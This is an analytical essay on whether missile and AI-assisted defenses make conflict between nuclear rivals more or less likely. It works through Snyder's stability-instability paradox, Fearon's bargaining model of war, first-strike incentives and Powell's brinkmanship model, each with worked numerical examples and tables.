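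On the brinkmanship reading, a raid has a small but real chance of escalating to a strategic attack. In the hypothetical border crisis, a shield that halves the deaths from such an attack would cut expected deaths from 10,000 to 5,000, so some raids that looked too dangerous before may now look worthwhile.

But the shield may also change the chance of a strategic attack, which can happen because a government orders it or because events get out of control. Mutual vulnerability makes a deliberate order very unlikely. A shield makes giving that order less suicidal for the government it protects, so the threat becomes easier to believe. If the chance of a strategic attack in the border crisis rose from 1 in 500 to 1 in 250, the catastrophic downside would be back at 10,000 and the raid would be no more attractive than before.

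The popular analogy between the paradox and AI defenses fails because "stability" in Snyder's argument means that neither side could gain by striking first, not that a war would be mild. His argument depends on war being as terrible as possible for both sides, because that makes threats to start one unbelievable. A defense makes war milder for the side that has it, which may make the balance less stable in Snyder's sense. The political scientist Robert Powell (2003) complained that most studies of national missile defense had not drawn directly on nuclear deterrence theory, and the analogy is an example of the mistakes this can cause.

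AI could also change the chance of losing control. Johnson argues that AI-enabled weapons speed up fighting and reduce human control over it. He is skeptical that better information will make up for this, and points out that Israel misjudged both Hamas's abilities and its intentions before the attack of October 2023, despite having some of the best electronic intelligence in the world. A defense that reduced the damage from strategic attack but made crises harder to stop could leave the catastrophic risk about the same.

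### When both sides have a shield

If two nuclear rivals each had a defense that would stop nearly all of the other's warheads, escalation would be survivable, and the fear that had made both sides careful would fade. This worry dates back at least to the 1980s, when President Reagan planned a complete missile defense and Time's *Upsetting a Delicate Balance* reported that superpowers released from the "suicide pact" of nuclear deterrence might be more likely to fight a conventional war.

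Jervis's work suggests two reasons for thinking so. Without the prospect of nuclear ruin, he argues, states would put great effort into finding ways to win with smaller losses, and occasionally one would believe it could win quickly, as Germany did in 1939 and 1940 and Israel did in 1967. Leaders would also have more time to change their minds, because a conventional war usually has to last a long time before it does enormous damage, whereas a nuclear war could destroy both countries within hours. A government can therefore start a conventional war and still hope to negotiate if its losses become intolerable. If both sides had good defenses, leaders would again have the option of starting a war and then stopping it.

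If the brinkmanship reading is right, shields on both sides should lead to more low-level conflict, and probably more severe conflict. Jervis compared better control over nuclear crises to better brakes on a car in a game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. With better brakes, the drivers would go faster to be just as intimidating. Johnson applies this analogy to AI in nuclear command systems, and it also fits shields. If a border raid no longer frightens an opponent whose cities are safe, a government that relies on fear may try a larger attack.

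The red-line reading implies a smaller change in the number of conflicts, because nuclear fear wasn't restraining small fights. But once defenses work, a clash could grow into a major conventional war without either side risking annihilation. A weaker state would therefore have more reason to avoid starting one, while a stronger state might welcome the chance. The number of raids could even fall while the worst of them became much larger.

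How good would the defenses have to be? The political scientist John Mueller thought that modern conventional war was terrible enough to keep the great powers at peace without nuclear weapons. He wrote that jumping from the fiftieth floor is more frightening than jumping from the fifth, but anyone who finds life even slightly satisfying will do neither. Jervis replied in 1988 that the difference matters a great deal, because most people in the defeated Axis countries survived the Second World War and many went on to prosper, but societies might never recover from a nuclear war.

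Whichever of them is right, a shield that only halved the deaths from a nuclear attack would probably change little, because a government unwilling to lose five million people over a border dispute is unlikely to accept losing two and a half million. This effect would become large only if shields reduced the damage to roughly that of a conventional war, and they are nowhere near doing that against the biggest arsenals. For now, the argument applies mainly to states with small arsenals, or to cyberattacks, where a country can at least hope to restore what it has lost.

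### When only one side has a shield

If only one side has defenses, its threats become more believable and its opponent's become less so. Kurita describes a Cold War "damage limitation" school that hoped to gain this advantage by combining strikes on Soviet nuclear forces with strategic defenses. Its members argued that if the United States could survive a nuclear war in reasonable shape, Moscow would again have to take seriously the threat of nuclear retaliation for an invasion of Western Europe.

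The Heritage Foundation (2026), an American think tank that supports larger missile defenses, similarly argues that an adversary is less likely to start even a conventional conflict if it expects the United States to blunt its attack and can't blunt the American response. This follows from the red-line reading, in which small attacks are attractive because the victim can't credibly threaten to escalate. If the victim gains a credible threat, attacks on it should become rarer.

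But the same reasoning implies that a state with a shield will attack more often if it wants something from its neighbor, because it has less to fear from retaliation and its neighbor can no longer deter it by threatening to escalate. Bermant (2026), in *Why Missile Defense Now Raises the Risk of War*, makes this case and describes a "delusion of invulnerability" that tempts leaders to take risks. He and Heritage can both be right if they have different states in mind. A satisfied power's shield should discourage small wars more than the shield of a power with unsettled claims, although few states would put themselves in the second group.

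Kapur's argument helps with India and Pakistan, which are harder to classify. If Pakistan can sponsor small attacks only because India fears nuclear escalation, an Indian shield that reduced this fear would free India to respond with more force. Pakistan, expecting a heavier response, might then sponsor fewer attacks, but each remaining attack would probably lead to more fighting than before. The net result would depend a lot on how much control Pakistan has over the militants India blames it for. If some act on their own, an Indian shield would do little to discourage them but would still make Indian strikes heavier.

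On the brinkmanship reading, the shield raises its owner's resolve, meaning the risk of catastrophe it will accept in order to prevail. We should therefore expect the owner to start or prolong more confrontations, at least until its rival learns to give way early. If the rival gives way, there could be more coercion but less fighting, and a count of armed clashes would miss much of the effect. A rival that won't give way can try to restore the danger by building more missiles or making their early use more likely. The Atlantic Council expects a comprehensive American shield to drive adversaries to invest in their nuclear forces and in countermeasures. The rival's army might also grow or shrink, because in a model from *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, the risk of accidental escalation can raise or lower the conventional forces a state needs for deterrence.

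### When the shield only has to catch what survives a first strike

A weak defense can be far more useful to a state that strikes first, because the defense then has to stop only the weapons that survive that strike. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that a state can deter an attack only if it could strike back afterward, however large its arsenal was beforehand.

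Suppose a state has 300 warheads and no decoys, and its rival has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting. The table shows how many warheads would reach the rival's territory, depending on how much of the arsenal the rival destroys first.

| Share of warheads destroyed in a first strike | Warheads left to retaliate | Warheads that get past 44 interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 276 |
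| 90% | 30 | 10 |
| 95% | 15 | 1.5 |
| 99% | 3 | practically none |

If the rival waits to be attacked, the interceptors hardly help, and 276 warheads get through. If it strikes first and destroys 95 percent of the arsenal, the interceptors cut the retaliation from 15 warheads to one or two. The first-strike incentive is the difference between these outcomes, and most of it comes from the first strike itself. The last few percentage points of the arsenal matter a great deal because ten warheads could still destroy ten cities, so an attacker would need to be very sure that it had found nearly every submarine and mobile launcher.

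AI might provide that confidence, or at least appear to. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware roughly tenfold. A country ahead in AI could then build what it needed for a disarming strike faster than its rival could build countermeasures.

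The paradox doesn't apply when one side has something close to a full first-strike capability, because Snyder made it conditional on neither side having one. He also wrote that smaller conflicts could upset the nuclear balance. A limited war that one side is in danger of losing, for example, could sharply increase the harm and risk of not striking first. When one side can nearly disarm the other, any border clash might have the same effect.

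Both readings therefore imply fewer low-level conflicts, at least at first. On the red-line reading, small fights have lost the limit on escalation that made them safe. On the brinkmanship reading, each one carries much more risk, so a cautious government will start fewer of them. This fits the finding in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) that disputes between nuclear states are more common when the balance between them is stable. The state with the advantage may be less cautious, however, since a rival that fears losing its arsenal has a strong reason to back down.

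The vulnerable state may decide to fire while it still can. Jervis thought first-strike incentives would rarely matter in calm times but could be enough to cause a war when both sides already expected one. He also thought strategists had exaggerated the problem. States start wars for political reasons, he argued, and it is hard to find even one past war that both sides would have wanted to undo as soon as it started. A government reasonably satisfied with its position may hold back even when striking first would give it an advantage.

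Jervis also noted that a state that expects its position to get much worse can have good reason to attack even when striking first offers only a slight advantage, a danger the usual analysis leaves out. A shield takes years to build, and a rival can watch the construction. The most dangerous period might come before the shield works, when the rival can still get through but expects to lose that ability.

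Fewer small conflicts would not necessarily make people safer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that fear of a disarming strike reduces the number of small conflicts over twenty years from four to one, but raises the chance that each leads to a strategic attack from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50. If a strategic attack would kill five million people, expected deaths from such attacks rise from 40,000 to 100,000. If the state with the shield struck first and its plan worked, nearly all of the dead would be on the other side.

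## Does making war less costly make it more likely?

The standard theory of war only partly supports the intuition that a state will fight more often if a working defense lowers its costs of fighting. Lower costs can make war more likely, make it less likely or have no effect, depending on whose costs fall and how.

### Why costly war leaves room for a deal

War destroys things that the two sides could have kept. If both governments knew how a war would end, they could agree on that result beforehand and avoid the losses from fighting, so the puzzle is why they ever fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) built a simple model around this puzzle.

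He imagines two people dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or they can fight, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, minus $20), so neither should accept less than $30. Any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than a fight would. This set of peaceful settlements is called the bargaining range.

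Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1 in total. A would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. A expects *p* − *a* from fighting, and B expects 1 − *p* − *b*. Both would rather accept any division that gives A between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* than fight, so the bargaining range is *a* + *b* wide. If one state's army gets stronger, the range moves in that state's favor but doesn't get narrower. That is why Lake and Wan (2025) write that power affects who gains more from a settlement but not how likely war is.

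Fearon measures these costs relative to the stakes, so a war over something trivial counts as costly even if few people would die in it. Between nuclear rivals, the cost of any fight also includes the risk of catastrophe, which effective defenses would reduce. If defenses cut each side's cost of fighting from $20 to $10 in Fearon's example, the range of deals both sides prefer to war shrinks from $30–$70 to $40–$60. Some range would remain even if fighting cost each side $1. In this model, low costs alone can't explain a war. Something must also stop the two sides from reaching a deal or keeping it.

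Private information can stop rival governments from finding a peaceful settlement. Each government knows things about its own strength and willingness to fight that its rival doesn't, and each has a reason to exaggerate. On July 21, 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg."

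Sometimes a state would like to tell the truth about its strength but can't do so without weakening its position. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence, and sharing it might have persuaded Russia to compromise, but doing so would also have given away the plan of attack. A state with a good missile defense has a similar problem, because proving that the defense works may show a rival how to beat it.

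The other obstacle, which Fearon calls a commitment problem, arises when the two sides can see a deal that would suit them both but know that one of them will later have a reason to break it. He also considers disputes over things that nobody can divide, such as a throne, but finds this explanation for war less convincing. Powell (2006) argues that such disputes are commitment problems too.

### A worked example

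This calculation uses the standard model with invented numbers. A and B each have an even chance of winning a war. War would cost A an amount *a*. Only B knows how much war would cost B, but A knows that the amount is equally likely to be anywhere between *l* and *h*. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or goes to war.

If A asks for *y* more than its expected share of 0.5, B is left with 0.5 − *y*. B would get 0.5 minus its cost by fighting, so it fights if its cost is less than *y*. A therefore chooses *y* to maximize

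chance that B accepts × *y* − chance that B fights × *a*

The solution is

*y* = (*h* − *a*) / 2

chance of war = (*h* − *a* − 2*l*) / (2(*h* − *l*))

as long as *y* is at least *l*. Otherwise A asks for *l*, and there is no war.

Let *a* be 0.3, *l* be 0.1 and *h* be 0.9. A asks for 0.3 more than its expected share, or 0.8 of everything in dispute. B fights if its cost is below 0.3, and there is a 25 percent chance of that. If they fight, A loses 0.3 and B loses an average of 0.2, so the expected loss is 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125. The table shows what happens when defenses reduce these costs in different ways.

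| Change | A's cost | B's cost | A's demand | Chance of war | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.8 | 25% | 0.125 |
| Halve every cost | 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.45 | 0.65 | 25% | 0.0625 |
| Subtract 0.1 from every cost | 0.2 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.8 | 37.5% | 0.131 |
| Cut only A's cost | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.9 | 37.5% | 0.131 |
| Halve only B's costs | 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.45 | 0.575 | 6% | 0.023 |
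| B's shield may or may not work | 0.3 | 0 to 0.9 | 0.8 | 33% | 0.15 |

When A raises its demand, it gets a little more if B accepts. If B fights, A gives up what B would have conceded to a smaller demand and also suffers the losses of war. If only A's losses from war are reduced, A has less to lose when B fights, so it demands more and war becomes more likely.

Halving every cost reduces what A could win and what it could lose in the same proportion, so A accepts the same risk of war. Wars are just as frequent, and each does half the damage. Subtracting 0.1 from every cost leaves A as unsure about B as before, because B's possible costs still span a range 0.8 wide. But A now loses less if it guesses wrong, and the toughest possible B would lose nothing by fighting. Wars become more frequent, and the damage from the extra wars slightly outweighs the savings in each one.

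Halving B's costs makes war less likely, which is the least intuitive of these results. The reason is that it also halves A's uncertainty about those costs, from a spread of 0.8 to one of 0.4. A then has less to gain by betting that B's costs are high, but still loses 0.3 if it is wrong and they fight, so it demands little more than half of what is at stake. B's expected payoff nearly doubles, from 0.225 to 0.43, usually without a fight. *High Valuations, Uncertainty, and War* (Malone and Spaniel, 2021) finds that if a state is unsure of its opponent's material costs, war can become less likely when the stakes are worth more. This result is closely related, because valuing the stakes more has the same effect in Fearon's model as facing lower costs.

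Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, mentions that an effective ballistic missile defense might make war more likely by lowering its costs on all sides. He reasons that negotiations are more likely to fail when the bargaining range is narrower, though he calls this "something of a conjecture." The example shows that the effect on the chance of war depends on how the range narrows. Halving every cost halves the width of the range but leaves the chance of war at 25 percent.

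### Which kind of reduction would a shield bring?

A shield that stops half of a rival's missiles mainly reduces missile damage, so it doesn't match the row that halves every cost. A government also counts dead soldiers, lost trade, and the anger of its own voters, and a shield doesn't change those much. The rival can probably estimate the missile damage fairly well and is more likely to be unsure about the government's other costs. If so, the shield subtracts a known amount and leaves the uncertainty in place, as in the subtraction row, where war becomes more likely.

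The rival might instead be unsure how much the protected state wants the disputed territory. The model measures costs relative to the stakes, so in this case a shield that halved all the damage would halve every possible value of the cost and cause no extra wars. Nobody has measured which kind of uncertainty matters more between real rivals, so the model can't be used to tell which row describes India and Pakistan.

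Which state is protected matters at least as much. Protecting only A, the state that wants a change, raises the chance of war by half. A shield that reliably halves the costs of war for B, the state facing the demand, cuts that chance by three-quarters. Schram finds a similar division in *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*. Nuclear risk makes fighting worse for both sides, which helps deterrence when the main need is to make a challenger's attack costly but hurts it when the challenger doubts that the defender would fight at all. Both results fit the earlier distinction between shielding a satisfied power, which should discourage small wars, and shielding a state with unsettled claims.

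The last row of the table covers a shield that might fail. B would suffer slightly less from war on average, but A can no longer tell whether B would suffer 0.9 or nothing. The chance of war rises to 33 percent, and the expected loss is the highest in the table. AI defenses may be especially prone to this problem because satellites can count launchers but can't show how well the software would perform in a real attack, and a defender that revealed the software's strengths or flaws would help the attacker.

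### When nobody can enforce the deal

Commitment problems don't depend on uncertainty, and where they exist, even a proportional cut in the costs of fighting can cause a war. Fearon's example is two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can believe the other's promise of peace.

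Between states, a settlement holds only if

chance of winning by striking first − chance of winning after being struck < A's cost + B's cost

Suppose a state wins 75 percent of the time when it strikes first and 25 percent when it is struck first, a difference of 0.5. If war costs each side 0.3, the combined cost is 0.6, and some settlements hold. If shields on both sides halve those costs, the combined cost falls to 0.3 and no settlement holds, even though both states would still prefer peace to war. Fearon doubts that this has ever caused a war by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders had extreme faith in attacking first, he finds none who reasoned that war was inevitable whatever the diplomats agreed. He thinks large first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle.

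Fearon considers preventive war more common. A declining state may attack now because its rival can't promise not to use its future strength. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Suppose a rising state's chance of winning a war will grow from 50 to 60 percent next year, and both states value each year's benefits at 90 percent of the previous year's. By Fearon's formula, the declining state should attack now if its losses from fighting would be worth less than four years of everything in dispute. If they would be worth six years, it would accept the change. A shield that halved those losses to three years' worth would make it attack.

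*Putin's Preventive War* argues that Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine fits this logic, as does Israel's 1956 attack on Egypt. Building a shield can create such a situation as well as worsen an existing one, because it makes the builder a rising state. The rising state could in principle avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength. Eighteenth- and nineteenth-century states sometimes allowed their rivals compensating gains for this reason, and a government could similarly limit the size of its shield.

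### Raids that replace wars

In Fearon's model, states can only settle or fight a war, which leaves out most low-level conflict. Kenkel and Schram (2023) list some of the options in between, including sanctions, support for an adversary's enemies, cyberattacks and drone strikes. Researchers call limited force "hassling" when a state uses it to slow a rival's rise. Schram (2021), in *Hassling*, argues that it can help avert a preventive war, because a state that can weaken its rival with small operations has less need to start one.

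An invented example shows how raids with small losses for the attacker can both replace a war and break a peace. A declining state faces two rivals that are building new weapons. It can accept the buildup, fight a major war, or carry out raids that prevent two-thirds of the harm. The table gives its losses for each choice, including losses from fighting.

| Choice | Serious dispute | Minor dispute |
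|---|---|---|
| Accept the new weapons | 30 | 12 |
| Major war | 25 | 25 |
| Raids, if they cost 20 | 30 | 24 |
| Raids, if they cost 5 | 15 | 9 |

When raids are expensive, the state fights a major war in the serious dispute and stays at peace in the minor one. When they are cheap, it chooses raids in both, so there are two low-level conflicts and no major war. But a dataset of militarized interstate disputes, which counts threats, displays and uses of force between two states, would show an increase from one dispute to two.

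Current defenses resemble the cheap-raid case. They can blunt the drones and conventional missiles a rival would probably use to answer a raid, but not a large nuclear attack, so they should lower the cost of raids without lowering the cost of strategic war much. A much better shield could reverse the benefit. If it also cut the cost of a major war from 25 to 10, the state in the example would choose war in the serious dispute, because 10 is less than 15.

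Being better at hassling a rival can also backfire. *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram) examines a rising state that doesn't know how well its rival can hassle it, and so doesn't know how fast it can grow without provoking a response. A rival with better means of hassling can end up worse off, because the rising state adapts. *Hassling as Money Burning* (Liu 2021) adds that two states may keep up wasteful and inconclusive operations that both would like to end, since ending them could lead to a preventive war. If this is right, some border fighting persists because it is wasteful, and a defense that prevented the losses might stop the fighting from serving as a commitment.

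These results are all theoretical. They show that low-level conflict can increase while major war decreases, but not how often raids replace wars rather than add to the fighting.

### Safe wars behind strong defenses

Many scholars expect stronger defenses to bring peace. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera argues that war is more likely when conquest is easy, citing case studies of ancient China and of Europe and the United States since 1789. In the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do best when defense has a large advantage, because attacking is difficult and a small army is enough to deter attack.

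The offense–defense balance is the value of attacking compared with the value of defending. A fortress shifts it toward defense by making an attack less likely to succeed. A missile shield that protects attackers and defenders equally reduces the damage from war without changing the balance, so the peaceful effects attributed to strong defenses don't automatically extend to such a shield.

In a 1997 paper, Fearon tested the usual view against European history and found nearly the reverse. From 1648 to 1789, improved fortresses made wars a series of slow sieges, and victories were rarely decisive. Defense was strong by the usual standards, yet great powers fought each other 20 times, about once every seven years. After Napoleon, mass armies and railways made quick and decisive victories possible, but great powers fought each other only four times between 1815 and 1913.

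Fearon's explanation is that strong defenses made war safe for the rulers who started it. Before the French Revolution, a king could fight over a frontier town without much fear that an enemy army would reach his capital, and no great-power monarch lost his throne after a war, whether to an enemy or to his own subjects. Later, a few lost battles could end a regime. In the paper's numerical example, a cautious state with equal chances of total victory and total defeat would settle for about 25 percent of the disputed territory. If a stalemate is also possible and all three outcomes are equally likely, the state would accept no less than about 32 percent. Because war is less risky, there are fewer settlements that both sides prefer to fighting.

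Nuclear weapons fit the explanation because they made every border war between nuclear states carry some risk of annihilation. A shield that removed the risk would bring back something like the conditions of the eighteenth century, when rulers could fight for limited aims at the edge of their territory. Those wars were deadly, and they could last a long time because nothing forced the rulers to stop. Between 1648 and 1789, the average war involving a great power killed about 152,000 soldiers in battle, and the median length was four years. Between 1815 and 1913, the average was fewer than 39,000 and the median was less than ten months.

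The historical evidence is suggestive but limited. Four great-power wars are too few to support a strong conclusion, and wars involving at least one great power fell only from 0.22 to 0.18 a year. Part of Fearon's explanation is also unrelated to fortresses: the French Revolution changed what subjects expected of their rulers. The record within the later period is more persuasive. Britain, France and Russia fought many wars at the edges of their empires, where defeat could not bring an enemy to London, Paris or St. Petersburg. Germany, which had the least protected borders of the major European powers, fought in less than half as many.

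### What the model leaves out

Governments rarely make a single offer that the other side must either accept or fight over. Powell (1996) studies a different form of bargaining, in which the chance of war depends on the gap between what each state already has and what it could expect to win by fighting. Suppose a state holds 40 percent of a disputed territory but has a 50 percent chance of winning all of it in a war. Fighting is attractive only if it costs less than 10 percent of the territory's value. Halving the cost from 16 to 8 percent would make the state willing to fight, even though the same cut had no effect on the chance of war in the single-offer example. If the state already held 50 percent, no reduction in cost would make it willing to fight. On this model, shields should be most dangerous where a state holds much less than it could expect to win by fighting.

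Governments also communicate before they fight, but in Fearon's model words alone don't reduce the risk of war, because a state would claim to be tough whether or not it was. Actions can be more convincing if a less determined state wouldn't take them. Fearon includes limited military engagements among these costly signals. A raid is less risky for a state with strong defenses, so it reveals less about how far that state would go, and the state may need a larger raid to be taken seriously.

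The model can't predict particular wars either. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that if war comes from uncertainty, explaining why one crisis led to war and another didn't is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. A single clash after a state builds a shield would therefore be very weak evidence that the chance of war had risen from 25 to 37.5 percent, and any test would need to cover many crises.

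For missile defense, the model's most serious omission may be that it treats each state as one person. Fearon set aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while others bear the costs, although he thought them very important in practice. *The Reasons for Wars* (Jackson and Morelli 2009) includes such leaders in its survey of explanations. Suppose A's shield protects only its government, so that war would cost the country 0.3 but its leader acts as if the cost were 0.1. In the worked example, the chance of war rises from 25 to 37.5 percent, as it would if the country's cost fell to 0.1. But the country would still lose 0.3 in a war, so the expected loss for both states together rises from 0.125 to about 0.21.

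Leaders who go to war also risk losing power, which interceptors can't prevent. A study by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which Fearon cites, found that 18.8 percent of regimes that went to war between 1815 and 1975 fell violently during the war or within three years of its end. For regimes that started a war and lost it, the figure was 44 percent. Even with perfect defenses, a leader who expects to lose a war, and to lose office as a result, would have a reason for caution.

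## Who takes more risk when one side is protected?

The bargaining models treat war as a single event that each side either chooses or avoids, but nuclear rivals usually compete by taking steps, such as moving troops or striking an air base, that raise the risk of events getting out of control. Each side hopes the other will back down first. In the standard model of this contest, a state with a missile defense runs more risk and its opponent runs less. These changes don't cancel out, and against a determined opponent, the protected state can become more likely to be hit by a nuclear weapon than if it had no defense.

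### How a defense raises resolve

Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, turns Thomas Schelling's idea of brinkmanship into a formal model. How far a state will go depends on its resolve, the highest risk it will accept. Suppose that winning the dispute is worth *w* to it, backing down costs *s*, and a nuclear attack would cost *d*. If the state has to run a risk *r* of attack in order to win, it expects *w*(1 − *r*) − *dr*. If it backs down, it gets −*s*. It should hold on as long as the first amount is at least as large as the second, which is true up to a risk of

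*R* = (*w* + *s*) / (*w* + *d*)

A defense that prevents a share *e* of the damage, from 0 for a useless system to 1 for a perfect one, reduces the cost of an attack to (1 − *e*)*d*. The state then acts as if its resolve were

*R*(*e*) = (*w* + *s*) / (*w* + (1 − *e*)*d*)

Powell calls this effective resolve, because the state cares no more about the dispute than before but behaves as if it did. If *w* is 10, *s* is 0 and *d* is 90, the state will run a risk of up to 10 percent without a defense. A defense that prevents half the damage raises the limit to 18 percent, and one that prevents 90 percent raises it to 53 percent, so the limit rises faster as the defense improves.

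### An auction with bids of risk

Powell treats a crisis as an auction in which each state privately decides how high it will let the risk climb. The crisis ends when the lower bidder quits, so the higher bidder wins and both run the risk that the lower bidder chose. If one state will accept a 6 percent risk and the other 2 percent, both run a 2 percent chance of disaster.

A state that is sure to lose this auction shouldn't bid, because the loser runs the same risk as the winner. Crises therefore occur only when the states are unsure which is more resolute. Even then, states bid far below their resolve. In Powell's baseline case, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less, and a state whose own resolve is 10 percent runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent. It would win a few more contests by holding on longer, but the crises that continued would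 become more dangerous.

In the full model, the United States first decides whether to intervene against a small nuclear state, and that state then decides whether to resist. They bid only if both choose to go on. As the American defense improves, the United States intervenes more often and bids higher, while its opponent resists less often and bids lower. These effects are slight until the defense is very good. More interventions and less resistance could mean either more or fewer armed clashes, so the model doesn't show whether small conflicts would become more common.

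The table shows results for the bidding stage, calculated from Powell's equations without the costs of conventional fighting. The opponent is what Powell calls a rogue, a state willing to take unusual risks. The United States is 90 percent sure that its opponent's resolve is 10 percent or higher, while the opponent thinks American resolve is as likely to be below 10 percent as above it.

| Effectiveness of the defense | Chance that the protected state would hold out longer | Chance that the crisis ends in a nuclear attack | Chance that a weapon strikes the protected state |
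|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 4% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 10% | 9.7% | 1.9% |
| 90% | 19% | 18% | 1.8% |
| 95% | 32% | 27% | 1.3% |
| 99% | 70% | 35% | 0.35% |

Without a defense, the United States nearly always gives way early, so there is little danger. As the defense improves, the United States holds out longer, and attacks become much more frequent. The interceptors stop most of them, but the chance that a weapon gets through stays above its original level until the defense is about 97 percent effective. Powell finds the same rise and fall in the full model, where the chance of an attack, successful or not, doesn't return to its original level until the defense is virtually flawless.

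When Powell wrote, the American system was reportedly meant to be 95 percent effective against a small attack. Former Defense Secretary William Perry expected it to be 80 to 90 percent effective on the test range and much less effective in real use. In the table, a strike is most likely when the defense is 80 to 90 percent effective.

### Why nobody has to be overconfident

A government can increase its own chance of suffering a nuclear strike without making any mistake. Suppose the state in the first example can win a dispute only by running a 15 percent risk of attack. Without a defense, it expects 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 90, or −5, and stays out. With a defense that it correctly believes has a 50 percent chance of stopping an attack, it expects 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 45, or 1.75, and enters the dispute. Its chance of being struck rises from zero to 7.5 percent, but it considers itself better off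 because the expected gain from winning outweighs the expected damage.

Powell contrasts this with a warning by Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter that leaders might overestimate a defense. Overconfidence would add to the danger. If the same government believed that its half-effective defense would prevent 90 percent of the damage, it would accept a risk of up to 53 percent when its limit should be 18 percent. At a risk of 50 percent, it would expect an average gain of 0.5 but actually face an average loss of 17.5.

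### Which assumptions matter most

The protected state doesn't become more willing to suffer a strike. In the first example, the highest chance of a strike that it will accept is *R*(*e*) × (1 − *e*), which falls from 10 percent without a defense to 9 percent with a half-effective one and 5 percent with a 90 percent effective one. Strikes become more likely in the table because the United States starts out far below that limit. Without a defense, it usually quits because it believes its opponent is tougher.

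The result depends heavily on that starting point. If the two states initially look equally resolute, the same equations give a 4.2 percent chance that a crisis ends in an attack when neither side has a defense. A half-effective defense on one side raises this to 4.7 percent, but the chance that a weapon strikes the protected state falls to 2.4 percent. With a 90 percent effective defense, the chance of an attack is 2.8 percent and the chance of a strike on the protected state is 0.3 percent. At that level, the defense makes it clear which side will hold out longer, and the opponent gives way sooner. These figures are for crises that have already begun, so a defense could still raise the total danger by leading its owner into more of them.

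In this model, an Indian shield would be most dangerous if Indian leaders now hold back because they think Pakistan would run greater risks, and less dangerous if the two sides already consider themselves evenly matched. Powell also expects a small state whose regime is in danger to be more resolute than almost any attacker, so he doubts that anything less than a nearly flawless defense would free the United States to overthrow a nuclear-armed government. This suggests that imperfect shields would affect limited disputes more than wars of conquest.

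Powell calls his parameter values suggestive, and his model simplifies in other ways. The stakes stay fixed throughout a crisis, although a government that has lost soldiers may find it harder to quit. The states decide only when to stop and can't slow or speed up the crisis. The model also works best for an attack with a few weapons. In a large salvo, some warheads would get through almost every time, so *e* is better read as the share of damage prevented.

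### From running risks to using force

In the 2003 model, states choose how long to hold on but not how hard to fight, a choice Powell added in 2015. Using more force gives a state a better chance of winning on the battlefield but makes nuclear escalation more likely. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* summarizes his results as showing that states use less force when the nuclear danger is greater, as in the Kargil War of 1999. By the same logic, a defense that makes escalation less damaging should let its owner use more force. Small conflicts might then become larger, even if not more frequent.

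*Threading the Needle* (2025) describes how a government manages this tradeoff. The government can limit an operation's area, size and duration, and avoid targets the opponent needs for retaliation, such as submarine bases or mobile missiles. The operation must still succeed within those limits, because an opponent that has lost nothing has no reason to make concessions. Few operations meet both requirements, so the paper predicts that successful coercion of this kind will be rare.

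A shield would let its owner accept the extra danger of a longer campaign or a wider set of targets. But the paper also argues that a state using force needs a strong nuclear arsenal of its own to deter its opponent from answering a local defeat with a tactical nuclear weapon. If the opponent has a shield, that arsenal deters it less, and limited attacks on it become more dangerous. A state with a shield might therefore carry out heavier raids and face fewer itself.

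### How much force deterrence needs

Schram (2025) uses a model to explain when protection makes an attack easier to deter. A defender decides how many forces to deploy, and a challenger decides whether to try to take something, such as a piece of territory. If the challenger tries, the defender either fights or gives way. Each day of fighting brings some chance that the war ends on the battlefield and some chance that it turns nuclear by accident.

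The model measures the defender's forces by *p*, its chance of winning a conventional war. Deterrence has two requirements. The defender must be willing to fight, which takes forces of at least

*p*_D = 1 − α*v*_D / (*c*_D + *nN*_D)

The challenger must also expect to lose more than it gains from fighting, which takes forces of at least

*p*_C = α*v*_C / (*c*_C + *nN*_C)

The defender needs the larger of the two. The subscripts D and C stand for defender and challenger, and *v* is the value each puts on the disputed territory. The cost of a day of conventional fighting is *c*. The daily chance of a nuclear accident is *n* and the damage from a nuclear exchange is *N*, so *nN* is the expected nuclear damage from each day at war. A higher α means wars end sooner on the battlefield.

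A missile defense lowers *N* for its owner. A defender that has one needs fewer forces to be willing to fight, but it needs more forces to deter a challenger that has one. The table uses a *c* of 1 and a hypothetical missile defense that cuts *nN* from 1 to 0.5. It compares a marginal territory, for which α*v* is 0.5 on both sides, with a prized one, for which α*v* is 1.2.

| Who has a shield | Force needed for a marginal territory | Force needed for a prized territory |
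|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Defender only | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Challenger only | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Both sides | 0.67 | 0.80 |

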